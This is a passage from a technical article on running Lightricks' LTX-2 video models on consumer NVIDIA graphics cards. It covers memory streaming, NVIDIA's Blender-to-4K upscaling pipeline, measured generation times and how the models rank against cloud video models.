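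The times at different resolutions also indicate that the RTX 5070 spends most of the 44 minutes on arithmetic rather than on copying weights. The amount of weights to copy is the same at every resolution, so smaller frames would hardly help if copying took most of the time. Going from 720p to 240p, which has about a ninth of the pixels, made the RTX 5070 almost 13 times as fast. The RTX 5090, which has 3.5 times as many cores, finished the 720p clip 2.6 times as fast as the RTX 5070.

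Streaming cuts the VRAM requirement, and the 720p run peaked at 9.94 GB. The system memory requirement is less clear because all the test PCs had about 128 GB, which NVIDIA notes isn't a measured minimum. Switching to FP8 shortened the RTX 5070's times by 11.5 to 26.6% across 21 tests, each of which NVIDIA ran once.

These times don't apply to LTX-2, which compresses video differently and needs only 11 passes in its distilled form, compared with 70 for Cosmos here. But they suggest that a small card's computing speed can matter more than its lack of VRAM if the PC has enough system memory.

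### Running LTX-2 on 6 to 12 GB

A card needs room for only one or two blocks at a time, plus the clip's working data. With enough streaming, the minimum VRAM therefore depends much more on the clip's size and the decoder than on the model's size.

higr, in *Could anyone share a workflow that enables the utilization of 8GB*, asked other users for help with an 8 GB card. The suggested set-up consists of:

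- the distilled transformer as a 4-bit GGUF file
- Gemma as a GGUF file too, for example in 2 bits
- the connectors and the two VAEs as separate files, with add-on nodes to load them
- a low resolution, such as 832×480.

The person who suggested it made "no promises" for 8 GB and guessed that 12 to 16 GB might work. Another user then reported generating ten-second clips at 1280×736 on a laptop with a 6 GB RTX 3050 and 44 GB of system memory. The user said it took under 15 minutes but had forgotten the exact time.

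That is believable if the user ran the distilled model in two stages. At 24 frames a second, such a clip needs about 11 times as much computation as one pass over a five-second 720p clip. The laptop card could be 65 times slower than an H100 and still finish in 15 minutes. But the post doesn't give the number format or the number of steps, so nobody could repeat the test exactly.

Other claims are harder to assess. One person in the same thread had heard of LTX-2 running in about 3 GB of VRAM, with a setting that keeps the weights off the card. zwukong wrote that an add-on node could reduce that to 1 GB. Neither gave a clip size or a time. *DeepBeepMeep/LTX-2* promotes WanGP, an alternative to ComfyUI for small or old cards, and advertises that 6 GB is enough "for certain models", but doesn't name LTX-2 as one of them.

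The laptop's owner recommended at least 32 GB of system memory, and the file sizes support this. A 4-bit transformer, a compressed text encoder and the other parts total about 30 GB, and Windows needs several more. With 32 GB, some files will probably have to reload from disk whenever the prompt changes. An 8-bit transformer adds another 6 GB.

In the discussion under rattus128's proposal, Kijai called it a misconception that low VRAM requires GGUF. On RTX 40 and 50 cards, GGUF also rules out the faster FP8 calculation. Kijai recommends GGUF mainly for PCs short of system memory, where a smaller file can keep the model from spilling onto the disk.

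## NVIDIA's 4K pipeline, from Blender scene to upscaled video

In NVIDIA's pipeline, the user controls the composition by building a scene in Blender, a free 3D program, and turning it into two still images that set how the clip starts and ends. LTX-2 then generates the clip at roughly 720p or 1080p, and RTX Video Super Resolution, NVIDIA's AI upscaler, enlarges each frame to 4K.

The current guide from NVIDIA uses LTX-2.3 and has these stages:

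| Stage | Input | Model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D objects | A description of the scene | Llama 3.1 8B, SANA and TRELLIS | 3D object files |
| Still pictures | A Blender scene and a prompt | FLUX.1 Depth | The first and last frames |
| Video | The two pictures and a prompt | LTX-2.3 | A clip at 1280×704 or 1920×1088 |
| Enlargement | The clip's frames | RTX Video Super Resolution | Frames 3,840 pixels wide |

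NVIDIA's example is a shot in the style of a 1960s puppet series. Two marionette pilots sit in a spaceship cockpit, and the camera moves between them to the front windows, where a space station floats outside.

### From a description to 3D objects

The user types "spaceship bridge", and Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, suggests objects for the scene and writes an image prompt for each one. SANA, an image generator from NVIDIA, makes preview pictures. The user picks the good ones, and Microsoft's TRELLIS turns each into a 3D object. Fukuyama told Creative Bloq, in *Why Nvidia's Blueprint might be the best tool you'll use*, that artists can start with these prototypes instead of spending hours searching for stock objects.

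TRELLIS works from a single picture, so strong shadows become part of the object's surface and a cluttered background leads to messy textures. NVIDIA recommends square pictures with even lighting and a plain background. If the shape is poor, increasing the number of "sparse structure" steps gives cleaner edges. Shape matters more than texture in this pipeline, because the next stage uses only the objects' distance from the camera.

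An add-on imports all the objects into Blender at once. If they are too small, NVIDIA suggests scaling them up by a factor of ten. Users can skip this stage by modeling or downloading objects themselves.

### From the Blender scene to two pictures

Delgado explains in *Control the Composition of AI-Generated Images With the NVIDIA AI Blueprint* that text alone is a poor way to describe composition, camera angles and object placement. A user can prompt for two pilots with a window between them, but can't easily describe exactly where each one sits or how high the camera is. In Blender, the user positions the objects and the camera directly.

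The software then makes a depth map, a greyscale image that records how far each point is from the camera. FLUX.1 Depth, an image model from Black Forest Labs, generates a realistic picture that matches both the depth map and the prompt. The map contains no colours or materials, so plain grey blocks can stand in for a control panel, and the user can change the style of the picture without moving anything in the scene.

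For the last frame, the user jumps to the end of an animated scene or adds a second camera. In the cockpit example, the second camera is closer to the windows. Both pictures come from the same scene, so the pilots, seats and windows have consistent positions and perspective.

Their appearance is less certain to match, because FLUX.1 makes the two pictures separately and a depth map doesn't record details such as a pilot's blonde hair. The user has to repeat such details in the prompt and check the results. If the pilot looks different in the two pictures, LTX-2.3 has to turn one version into the other during the clip.

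The 3D scene also controls only the first and last frames. LTX-2.3 never receives the scene itself, so it has to generate the movement between those frames. Lightricks' depth LoRA can make a clip follow an existing video's depth throughout, but NVIDIA's workflow doesn't use it.

This stage may be hard to set up now. NVIDIA's *3D Guided Generative AI* page marks this stage's software package as deprecated and tells users to move to another model, although the video guide still relies on the package. The guide also requires Blender 4.5 for this stage, but Blender 4.2 for generating objects. FLUX.1's licence restricts this version to non-commercial use.

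### Why the stages run one at a time

NVIDIA recommends finishing each stage before starting the next, so that each can use all of the PC's resources. NVIDIA says the 3D object generator needs 16 GB of VRAM and 48 GB of system memory. The image stage has the same requirements, and NVIDIA lists only the RTX 4080, 4090, 5080 and 5090, the laptop RTX 4090 and one workstation card as supported. A 16 GB card therefore doesn't have enough VRAM for both stages at once, let alone LTX-2.3.

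The stages can run separately because each one saves its results as ordinary files. Once the two pictures are on disk, FLUX.1 and TRELLIS no longer have to stay in memory.

Cards with 8 or 12 GB of VRAM do not meet the requirements for the first two stages, even though NVIDIA publishes LTX-2 settings for those cards. Their owners can still use the last two stages with photographs, drawings or pictures from another image model.

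### Animating between the pictures

In ComfyUI, the user opens the FirstFrame/LastFrame template for LTX-2.3, loads both pictures and describes the movement. The pictures already show the cockpit, so NVIDIA advises describing only what changes, in four to six sentences. The cockpit clip has 121 frames, or about five seconds of video, at 1280×704.

NVIDIA suggests 20 to 30 steps for drafts, at least 40 for the final clip, and a guidance scale of 3.0 to 3.5. These settings are for the full model, not the distilled one.

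The guide covers three common failures:

- **The clip doesn't end on the chosen picture.** NVIDIA calls this a known issue. The first remedy is to raise the last picture's strength to 1.0. If that isn't enough, the user can change its position from −1, the last frame, to −12. At 24 frames a second, this places it about half a second before the end and gives the model a few frames to settle. The match also gets worse in longer clips, so NVIDIA recommends no more than 121 frames.
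- **The subject's appearance changes.** NVIDIA describes this "subject drift" as a limitation of the model. It recommends clips of at most five seconds, one clear movement at a time and a CFG of 3.0 to 3.5. For a character who appears in many clips, a LoRA trained on that character helps significantly.
- **The video is completely black.** The number of frames may be invalid, or the text encoder may not have loaded. The workflow may also lack a node called LTXVCropGuides. ComfyUI adds the guide pictures to the latents as extra frames, and this node removes them before decoding.

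Elsewhere in the guide, NVIDIA recommends staying under 257 frames, or nearly 11 seconds, to balance coherence and speed. The five-second limit is safer for a clip that must end on a specific image.

### From 720p or 1080p to 4K

The user connects the upscaler node between the VAE decoder and the node that creates the video file. It changes only the pictures, so the soundtrack stays the same. NVIDIA recommends enlarging a 720p clip three times and a 1080p clip twice:

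| | 720p route | 1080p route |
|---|---|---|
| Frame from LTX-2.3 | 1280×704 | 1920×1088 |
| Enlargement of width and height | 3× | 2× |
| Final frame | 3840×2112 | 3840×2176 |
| Pixels per frame from LTX-2.3 | 0.90 million | 2.09 million |
| Pixels per final frame | 8.11 million | 8.36 million |
| Final pixels for each original pixel | 9 | 4 |

On the 720p route, LTX-2.3 generates one pixel for every nine in the final frame, and the upscaler estimates the other eight. On the 1080p route, the upscaler estimates three out of four. Upscaling the whole cockpit clip from 720p increases it from 109 million pixels to 981 million.

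If a 1280×704 clip looks good, NVIDIA suggests generating it again at 1920×1088 for a "nicer looking video". The movement in the new clip can differ, even with the same seed and the same two pictures, because the larger frame needs different starting noise.

Neither route produces the standard 4K television size of 3840×2160. The 1080p route produces 16 extra rows of pixels, which the user can crop. The 720p route is 48 rows short. RunComfy's *RTX Video Super Resolution* describes a setting for exact output dimensions, but using it to fill the missing rows would stretch the picture vertically by 2.3%. Thin black bars above and below the picture would fill them without distortion.

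The enlarged frames also need a lot of memory, because NVIDIA's upscaling software returns colours as 32-bit numbers and the ComfyUI node returns all the frames together. The 121 frames of the cockpit clip take up about 11.8 GB, and a 20-second clip would take up about 47 GB. The upscaler itself is small, but a PC with 32 GB of system memory may need to process a long clip in parts.

### How RTX Video Super Resolution works

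NVIDIA released the upscaler in 2023 to improve streamed video in the Chrome and Edge browsers. NVIDIA's *Pixel Perfect* explains that it enlarges a frame with a conventional method and then adds a correction:

$$y = U(x) + r(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original frame, $U(x)$ is the conventionally enlarged frame, and $r(x)$ is the correction, which a neural network predicts at the final size. Conventional enlargement makes the cockpit look smooth but soft. The correction sharpens each edge by darkening one side and lightening the other. It also removes the blocks and halos that video compression leaves.

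The network is much simpler than LTX-2. According to *DLPP*, NVIDIA's information page for the model, the network processes one frame at a time and receives only the pixels. It therefore can't use a prompt to identify a blurry patch as a woollen sleeve, or use detail from the next frame, where the sleeve may be clearer.

NVIDIA trained the network on its own camera footage and on recordings of popular games. The camera footage had no close-ups of people and didn't show the faces of passers-by, so the training data may have contained few real faces. In a separate section of its *DLPP* documentation, NVIDIA warns that heavily distorted video can cause "unwanted patterns" in the output.

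The upscaler's origins in streaming also affect its settings. The ComfyUI node offers Low, Medium, High and Ultra, and NVIDIA recommends Ultra. But NVIDIA's *Video Super Resolution* documentation describes the modes with these names as suited to typical compressed video, and frames fresh from LTX-2.3's decoder haven't been through video compression. For cleaner video, NVIDIA has "high-bitrate" modes, which, according to its *API Reference*, protect fine detail by not removing compression artifacts. These may suit generated clips better, but they require NVIDIA's free Python package, which can enlarge video up to four times and also works on RTX 20 cards.

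### Enlarging frames or enlarging latents

LTX-2's own upscaler enlarges the latents before decoding. The denoising steps that follow use the prompt, so the model can add details such as the weave of a sleeve, but they take time and memory and can change a face or a small object. RTX Video Super Resolution doesn't enlarge latents or run these denoising steps, but it works on any finished video, from any model or camera.

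A workflow can run NVIDIA's upscaler after LTX's two-stage run, enlarging the decoded frames from 1920×1088 to 3840×2176. The first stage, which sets the composition, works with one-sixteenth of the final number of pixels.

A test of another video model, MiniMax H3, shows the trade-off. Sogni Labs' *The Best Open-Weight 2K Upscaler for MiniMax H3 Video?* (2026) compared enlarging H3's latents with using FlashVSR, an AI upscaler for finished video. FlashVSR added sharper detail to single frames, but the detail shimmered during camera movement like that in the cockpit shot. Enlarging and refining the latents kept the detail steady but took 474 seconds on an RTX 5090, compared with 116 for FlashVSR.

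Users are working on ways to upscale latents. ComfyUI Wiki's *MMH3 Ultimate Upscale* (2026) describes a node that refines H3 video in tiles, so only one tile has to fit in VRAM. The node has an experimental version for LTX-2.5.

### Is it 30 times as fast?

In March, Fukuyama wrote that RTX Video Super Resolution is 30 times as fast at upscaling to 4K as "alternative popular local upscalers", but did not name them. NVIDIA gives a time of 2.59 milliseconds for a 1080p frame on an RTX 4090 at the Ultra setting, so 121 frames would take about a third of a second.

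A whole job takes much longer because the program also has to load the model, read the clip and write the new file. Sogni Labs timed complete jobs on an RTX 4090, enlarging a 6.6-second H3 clip to 2520×1440:

| Upscaler | Time | Compared with NVIDIA's |
|---|---|---|
| Lanczos (conventional, no AI) | 29 s | 0.7× |
| RTX Video Super Resolution, Ultra | 40 s | 1× |
| FlashVSR 1.1 | 186 s | 4.6× |
| SeedVR2 7B | 648 s | 16× |

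For complete jobs, NVIDIA's upscaler was 5 to 16 times as fast as the other AI upscalers. Subtracting the Lanczos time from each total gives a rough estimate of the AI processing time alone: 11 seconds for NVIDIA's upscaler, 157 for FlashVSR and 619 for SeedVR2. By that estimate, NVIDIA's upscaler was 14 times as fast as FlashVSR and 54 times as fast as SeedVR2, so NVIDIA's figure of 30 times is plausible for AI processing. Sogni Labs ran each method only once, and at 1440p, which has fewer than half as many pixels as 4K.

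Some alternatives are even slower. *TurboVSR* (2025), which presents a faster upscaler, reports that other diffusion-based methods took over 10 seconds per 1080p frame on an NVIDIA H20, a data-centre card. At that speed, upscaling the cockpit clip would take more than 20 minutes.

NVIDIA's January figures point to a similar ratio. TweakTown's *Upscale AI-generated videos to 4K from 720p with NVIDIA's RTX Video* reported that the new upscaler cut the time for a ten-second 4K clip from ten minutes to three. If the upscaler accounts for the whole saving and is 30 times as fast, upscaling fell from about 434 seconds to 14, and generating the clip took the other 166 seconds in both cases.

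Even low-end cards can run the upscaler. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia VSR Testing*, which tested the original browser version, found that an RTX 3050 used only 3 watts more with it on.

### What the enlarged picture looks like

NVIDIA's published quality scores provide little evidence about this. NVIDIA scored a few dozen YouTube videos with NIQE, an automatic measure for which lower is better. Conventional enlargement scored 6.43 and Ultra scored 5.42, but the Low setting scored 5.37, slightly better than Ultra. Either NIQE doesn't measure what Ultra improves, or Ultra doesn't improve much. NVIDIA relies mainly on its engineers' ratings of the videos, for which it gives no figures.

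In *How Accurate are Video Quality Models for Diffusion-Based Video Super-Resolution?*, Herb, Göring and colleagues (2026) had people rate video from six upscaling methods for a 4K screen. None of the automatic measures they tested matched the ratings closely enough to replace viewers. NVIDIA's upscaler wasn't among the six.

The most direct outside assessment comes from Upsampler, which sells online upscaling. Its *Best AI video upscaler models, compared* gives RTX Video Super Resolution two stars out of five, the lowest rating of the five models compared. Upsampler found it fast and free of flicker, but noted that it "does not invent new detail". FlashVSR got four stars, and SeedVR2 and an upscaler built on LTX-2.5 got five. Upsampler has a financial interest in the ranking because it charges 20 times as much for the LTX-2.5 upscaler as for NVIDIA's, but it does warn that the LTX-2.5 upscaler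 can change small faces, logos and text.

ComfyUI's documentation recommends Topaz Astra Creative for fixing AI-generated video, and Sogni Labs suggests NVIDIA's upscaler only when speed is all that matters. Both recommendations fit how NVIDIA's upscaler works. If a pilot's face is 60 pixels high in the original clip, it will be 180 pixels high in the 4K version, with cleaner outlines but hardly any more detail in the eyes. That may be enough for a storyboard or a clip watched on a phone. On a large screen, the 1080p route should look clearly better because the face starts out 50% larger.

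### When the promised parts arrived

On 6 January 2026, NVIDIA promised both the upscaler node and the complete workflow for February.

- **10 March:** NVIDIA announced at GDC that the upscaler was available in ComfyUI. The date comes from Wccftech's report.
- **26 March:** A Reddit thread about the full Blender-to-4K guide appeared, as Generative AI Newsroom's *NVIDIA Video Generation Guide* (2026) recorded. NVIDIA had therefore published the guide by then.

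If the node was released at the time of the GDC announcement, it was at least ten days late. The complete workflow may have been almost four weeks late. By then Lightricks had released LTX-2.3, so the finished guide used a newer model than the one NVIDIA had advertised at CES.

### What "4K" means

A video counts as 4K if it has enough pixels, regardless of how it was made, so NVIDIA's pipeline delivers 4K to within a few rows of pixels. "Native 4K" is a stronger claim because the model itself has to generate the detail at that resolution.

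Johnson's January claim of native 4K goes beyond what the technical documents support. HaCohen and colleagues describe generation only up to 1080p. NVIDIA's quick start guide repeats the 4K figure but recommends 540p or 720p clips. In its CES post, NVIDIA wrote that generating 4K video on a PC is "near impossible" with most models because they don't fit in VRAM.

The 4K claim may have come from the online service. In October 2025, AI News reported that customers could choose between 720p, 1080p, 2K and 4K, at different prices.

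The advertised maximum of 20 seconds at 4K and 50 frames a second would be a very large job for any single card. On the earlier estimate, one pass takes about 1,560 times as much computing as one pass over a five-second 720p clip, or about 32 minutes at the speed of the H100 test. The three steps of a second stage would take over an hour and a half. Processing the video in tiles would reduce this time a lot, but a GeForce card is slower than an H100.

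Neither Lightricks' announcement nor NVIDIA's guides include an example of a consumer card generating native 4K with settings and a generation time that others could check. Hippotes' test on an RTX 5090 went up to about 1920×1088. A short native 4K clip may well be possible with tiling and weight streaming, but the January publicity gave no evidence of one.

LTX-2.5 hasn't settled the matter. ComfyUI Wiki lists "native 4K HDR" among the model's new features. HDR (high dynamic range) lets a video show a wider range of brightness, so the sky outside the cockpit could be much brighter than the controls and still keep its detail. LTX-2.5 can also export EXR files, which film studios use for editing and colour work. These additions are useful to professionals, but they concern brightness and colour, not the number of pixels.

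The official ComfyUI workflows still work at much smaller sizes than 4K. Luxemburg's *LTX-2.5 Image-to-Video & Text-to-Video Workflow Guide* describes two-stage templates that go from 768×512 to about 1536×1024, less than a fifth of the pixels in a 4K frame. According to van Weelie, the speed LTX advertised for the new model, ten seconds of video in 6.8 seconds, was for 720p on two GB200 data-centre chips. A home user who wants a 4K file from LTX-2.5 will therefore most likely still use an upscaler. NVIDIA describes its Python package as a tool for SDR (standard dynamic range) video, so anyone who needs HDR should test the upscaling step first.

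## Measured speed and quality on consumer cards

In codeshrew's February 2026 test, an RTX 3090 took a little over three minutes to make a five-second 1080p clip with the distilled LTX-2. The published results include the settings.

### The RTX 3090 test

The PC had 24 GB of VRAM and 64 GB of system memory, and ran ComfyUI. Each clip had 121 frames at 24 frames a second. The model ran in its usual two stages, with eight steps in the first and three in the second, and CFG at 1.0.

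| Run | Time |
|---|---|
| 1280×720, FP8, model already loaded | about 96 s |
| 1920×1088, FP8, model already loaded | about 198 s |
| First run after starting, FP8 | about 3.5 min |
| First run after starting, BF16 | about 13 min |

(1280×720 isn't a valid size for LTX-2, so the smaller clips were probably 704 pixels high.)

The 1080p clip took only twice as long as the 720p one, although the earlier estimate was that it needs about three times as much computation. This is probably because about 45 seconds of each run went to work that takes the same time at both resolutions, such as processing the prompt and moving weights.

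The first FP8 run was at 720p, so loading must have taken about two of the 3.5 minutes. The BF16 file is larger, but a fast SSD can read the extra data in a few seconds. Most of the extra nine and a half minutes therefore came from system memory overflowing onto the disk. The RTX 3090 can't calculate in FP8, and codeshrew gives no time for BF16 once it has loaded. The test therefore shows that FP8 starts much faster on such a PC, but it doesn't show that FP8 generates faster.

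The user has to wait for loading again after every switch to another model. codeshrew says each switch takes 3 to 13 minutes and recommends making all the still pictures first, then all the videos.

In side-by-side comparisons at 1080p, codeshrew couldn't consistently tell the FP8 clips from the BF16 ones. That is one viewer's impression, but it fits Unsloth's finding that 8-bit frames stay sharp even when their composition changes.

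### Twelve prompts

codeshrew then ran 12 prompts from different genres at 1080p. The best clips showed a Victorian hallway lit by a flickering gas lamp, dew trembling on a spider's web, and a jazz pianist's hands on the keys. All three have little movement and a slow camera.

The failures had more going on:

- A bear and the salmon it was supposed to catch moved independently of each other.
- A Viking fleet had too many ships crammed together on flat water, and looked like a mediocre video game.
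- An astronaut floating outside a space station resembled a plastic figure on a string.
- The pianist's face warped in the last frames, when the camera reached it.

The sound was poor in every clip. The model produced generic background noise whatever the prompt asked for, and codeshrew advises replacing the soundtrack before sharing a clip.

Prompt wording also affected movement in the video. Photography terms, such as "shot on 35mm film" or "shallow depth of field", produced a still picture with a slow pan across it. Prompts that described events over time, such as wind catching a cape as the camera moves in, produced real movement.

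These are one person's judgments of a dozen clips from the distilled model. Lightricks had replaced the distilled files that contained the wrong VAE before the test, but codeshrew may still have used an old one. The old and new FP8 files both round to the 27.1 GB that codeshrew lists, so the size doesn't show which it was.

### Settings that broke the distilled model

Many online guides recommend settings for the full model. codeshrew tried them one at a time on the distilled one:

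| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| CFG from 1.0 to 4.0 | Severe colour distortion |
| Sampler from euler_ancestral to DPM++ 2M Karras | Heavy artifacts, like an old photo filter |
| Negative prompt added | No effect |
| Second stage from 3 steps to 5 | Backwards heads and bodies facing the wrong way |
| Second stage's starting noise from 0.909 to 0.975 | The same faults |

The sampler is the rule for moving the latents from one noise level to the next. The first and third results follow from the distilled model's built-in guidance, described earlier. The last follows from the noise formula. At a noise level of 0.909, the latents entering the second stage still contain 9% of the first stage's result, but at 0.975 they contain only 2.5%, which is too little to preserve the original layout, so the model generates a new one.

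The three-step limit may not apply in every case. Hippotes ran LTX-2.3 with four refining steps as a standard setting, so the harm from extra steps may depend on how they change the noise levels.

### Times on other cards

Hippotes' RTX 5090 test is similar enough to codeshrew's to compare, since both used 121 frames, a two-stage run and a final resolution of 1920×1088.

| Card | Model and format | Steps | Time |
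|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (24 GB) | LTX-2 distilled, FP8 | 8 + 3 | 198 s |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | LTX-2.3 distilled, BF16 | 8 + 4 | 87 s |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | LTX-2.3 distilled, FP8 | 8 + 4 | 61 s |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | LTX-2.3 distilled, NVFP4 | 8 + 4 | 54 s |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | LTX-2.3 full model with distillation LoRA, official FP8 | 8 + 4 | 63 s |

With FP8, the RTX 5090 was about 3.2 times as fast as the RTX 3090, but the test conditions differed. Hippotes had already processed the prompt and used faster attention code, which favors the RTX 5090, but the extra refining step slows it down. At these speeds, a minute of 1080p footage takes about 39 minutes on the RTX 3090 and 12 on the RTX 5090, if every clip is usable.

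The user who posted *LTX 2.5 Just Changed Local AI Video Forever!* often needs 10 to 15 attempts to get one scene right. For a five-second clip on codeshrew's PC, that many attempts would take 16 to 24 minutes at 720p or 33 to 50 minutes at 1080p. codeshrew suggests working out the prompt at 720p and then switching to 1080p, though the final clip will differ from the previews.

Other published times omit the generation settings, which matter more than the card. By the earlier estimate, a guided run at full size takes nine times as much computing as a distilled two-stage run for one five-second 1080p clip. Times should therefore be reported with the number of steps, the guidance and the number of stages.

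- **RTX 3060, 12 GB.** LabMike3D, in *LTX 2.5 on RTX 3060*, reports a 15-second clip in about five minutes with the default ComfyUI workflow at 960×544. It isn't clear whether that is the size before or after enlargement. A 15-second clip at 1920×1088 would need about five times the computing of codeshrew's, on a card with a third of the cores, so 960×544 was almost certainly the final size.
- **RTX 3060 again.** The user who needs 10 to 15 attempts lists "35sec / 20min" for a concert video made with the two-stage distilled workflow. It could be one long clip or several joined together.
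- **RTX 4090, LTX-2.5.** *LTX 2.5 (22B Distilled Transformer)*, which offers a home-made FP8 file, advertises "full video generation in ~99 seconds". That could describe a clip of any size or length.
- **RTX 4090, LTX-2.** CrePal's *NVFP8 vs NVFP4 for LTX-2 in ComfyUI*, on a company blog, gives 58 seconds for a four-second 720p clip in 16 bits and 32 seconds in FP8. The ratio of 1.8 is useful, but the times themselves can't go beside codeshrew's without the number of steps and stages.

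NVIDIA's time of 25 seconds to generate a four-second 720p clip on an RTX 5090 has the same problem. None of these times is for an RTX 5060, 5070 or 5080.

Lists of generation times also leave out failed runs. In *with RTX 5090 200GB RAM*, a user who had rented several such machines complained that LTX-2.3 ran out of memory even at 120 frames, although it had worked before. Software changes can matter as much as the card, so a time reported without a software version may not hold a few months later.

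### "Toe-to-toe" with the cloud models

NVIDIA claimed in January that results on a PC stood "toe-to-toe" with those of leading cloud models. Lightricks had published supporting evidence from a preference study and a public ranking.

HaCohen and colleagues had people compare clips for realism, sound and synchronization. They report that LTX-2 clearly beat Ovi, another open model, and was "comparable" to Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. They don't give the scores or the number of participants, so "comparable" could mean a tie or a moderate loss.

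Developers' own studies can also favor their models. *Speed by Simplicity* (2026), the developers' paper on the rival open model daVinci-MagiHuman, reports that raters preferred daVinci-MagiHuman in 60.9% of comparisons with LTX-2.3 and preferred LTX-2.3 in 21.9%. *CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a later test by outside researchers, scored LTX-2.3 higher, at 73.6 out of 100 compared with 67.7 for daVinci-MagiHuman.

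The ranking came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its voters see two clips made from the same prompt or picture and pick the better one without knowing which model made each. *Artificial Analysis Ranks LTX-2 Among Top AI Video Models* (Lightricks, 2025) reports third place for turning images into video and fourth for turning text into video. Both rankings were for the online service. Lightricks named LTX-2 Pro as the third-place model, and the weights came out two months later. Voters also did not judge sound, the model's main novelty.

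Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo scores, a system from chess. On the standard Elo scale, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Here $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

When voters could hear the clips, LTX-2 did much worse. The first two rows below come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and the last comes from its newer *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranking. Each ranking has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

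| Ranking, with sound | Newest model listed | Leader | Veo 3.1 | Best LTX version | LTX-2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video | May 2026 | 1,211 | 1,094 | LTX-2.3 Fast: 976, 18th of 23 | 904, 22nd |
| Image to video | August 2026 | 1,191 | 1,084 | LTX-2.5 Fast: 1,043, 20th of 31 | 871, 31st |
| Image to video, newer ranking | October 2026 | 1,140 | 1,028 | LTX-2.5 Fast: 984, 19th of 23 | not listed |

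LTX-2 Pro ranked third without sound in November 2025 and last with sound in August 2026. Stronger new models explain part of the drop, but Veo 3.1 was already available when LTX-2's weights came out. Veo leads LTX-2 Pro by 190 points in the text ranking, so voters would choose it in about three comparisons out of four, which is too large a gap to call "toe-to-toe". On silent clips, LTX-2 Pro still led all other open-weight models in the spring.

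LTX-2.5 comes much closer, trailing Veo 3.1 by 44 points in the newest of the three rankings, which means voters would pick Veo about 56% of the time. But Veo 3.1 is no longer near the top, and voters would prefer the current leader to LTX-2.5 about 71% of the time.

That leader, MiniMax H3, also has open weights. It scores 1,159 for text to video in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, followed by Pika's H3 Flex at 1,124 and the two LTX-2.5 versions at 939 and 938. For image to video, *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* has MiniMax H3 at 1,133, Hyperflow H3 at 1,120 and the two LTX-2.5 versions at 912 and 911. At these scores, voters would choose MiniMax H3 over LTX-2.5 in nearly four out of five comparisons in both rankings.

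These scores are for clips made with the online service, not on a home PC. "Fast" and "Pro" are versions of that service, and Artificial Analysis' *LTX-2 Pro Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* lists Lightricks as the provider used for LTX-2 Pro.

Another organisation, Arena, ranks a model called "LTX-2 19B", the name Lightricks uses for the downloadable files. Magic Hour (2026), which collects such rankings, recorded it in 31st place in April with a score of 1,122. A month later, the highest-scoring Google model had 1,372 (Arena, 2026). Scores shift as votes come in, but a gap of about 250 points would mean that voters chose the Google model over LTX-2 four times out of five.

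### Tests with fixed prompts

Researchers have also scored the models with software, which shows their weaknesses more clearly. For *AVGen-Bench*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026) downloaded the official LTX checkpoints and ran them with the recommended settings, so their test is the closest of these to home use. They gave each model 235 prompts for clips of about ten seconds at 720p. They used specialised programs to measure features such as lip movement, and a Google language model to assess whether each clip matched its prompt.

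The fast version of Veo 3.1 scored 67.9 out of 100, ahead of Sora 2 at 64.2, LTX-2.3 at 60.0 and LTX-2 at 56.6. LTX-2 trailed Veo most on text in the picture (25 against 75) and on following the whole prompt (67 against 86). It tied with Sora 2 for the best score on the basic physics of movement.

*OmniHuman* (2026), which tests videos of people, also ranks LTX-2 as the strongest open model overall. In scenes with two people, the person listening looked more realistic in LTX-2's videos than in those of any closed model. The closed models were well ahead in picture quality and in showing people handling objects. Quality fell from close-ups to long shots for all kinds of models. codeshrew saw the same pattern on the RTX 3090, where close-ups of hands and dewdrops looked good but fleets and bears looked poor.

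By November, the LTX models had nearly caught up with Veo 3.1 on simple clips. For prompts describing a single continuous shot, Liu and colleagues gave LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 73.6 each, Veo 3.1 74.5, and the best model, Seedance 2.5, 78.1.

LTX-2.5 did much worse on prompts with several shots, although Lightricks had presented connected shots as one of the model's new features. It scored 56.1, the lowest of nine models, compared with 56.9 for Veo 3.1 and 73.2 for Seedance 2.5. On producing the requested number of shots, LTX-2.5 scored 0.49 out of 1 and MiniMax H3 scored 0.98. Generating single shots and editing them together will probably produce a better sequence.

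### Known weaknesses, and what the later versions fixed

HaCohen and colleagues report that the January model's speech is less accurate in languages that are rare in the training data, that characters sometimes speak each other's lines, and that clips longer than about 20 seconds lose coherence or synchronization. The model also has no explicit reasoning, so any logical story has to come from the prompt.

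LTX-2 can generate clips of up to 20 seconds, but users saw subjects change well before that limit. In codeshrew's clip of a pianist, the man's face changed within five seconds, and NVIDIA recommends clips of five seconds at most to keep a subject consistent.

LTX-2.5 also still confuses speakers. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of single-shot prompts, its score for sound and speech fell from 75.8 with one speaker to 68.8 with several, the largest drop among the nine models. There is less evidence on languages. English and Chinese make up 79 of the 100 prompts in their speech category, so a good overall score is weak evidence of how well a model handles Hebrew or Swahili.

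The paper doesn't list poor sound, codeshrew's most general complaint, as a limitation. Zhou and colleagues gave LTX-2 6.84 out of 10 for sound quality, slightly more than either version of Veo 3.1. But that score measures how clean a recording is, so a clean recording of wind can score well even if the prompt asked for a clock. They also found that LTX-2 often produced gibberish when a prompt implied speech without giving the words, so it helps to write out the dialogue. Distillation may have made the sound worse in codeshrew's clips, but nobody has directly compared the sound of the distilled and full models.

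The next table shows what changed between versions. The middle column comes from Zhou and colleagues, and the last comes from Liu and colleagues' tests with single-shot prompts. The two groups used different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a cell.

| What they measured | LTX-2 to LTX-2.3 | LTX-2.3 to LTX-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lip-sync error (lower is better) | 4.76 to 2.00 | 1.11 to 3.15 |
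| Delay between action and sound (lower is better) | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Writing in the picture | 25 to 54 | 0.70 to 0.65 |
| Consistent faces | 49 to 45 | 30 to 48 |
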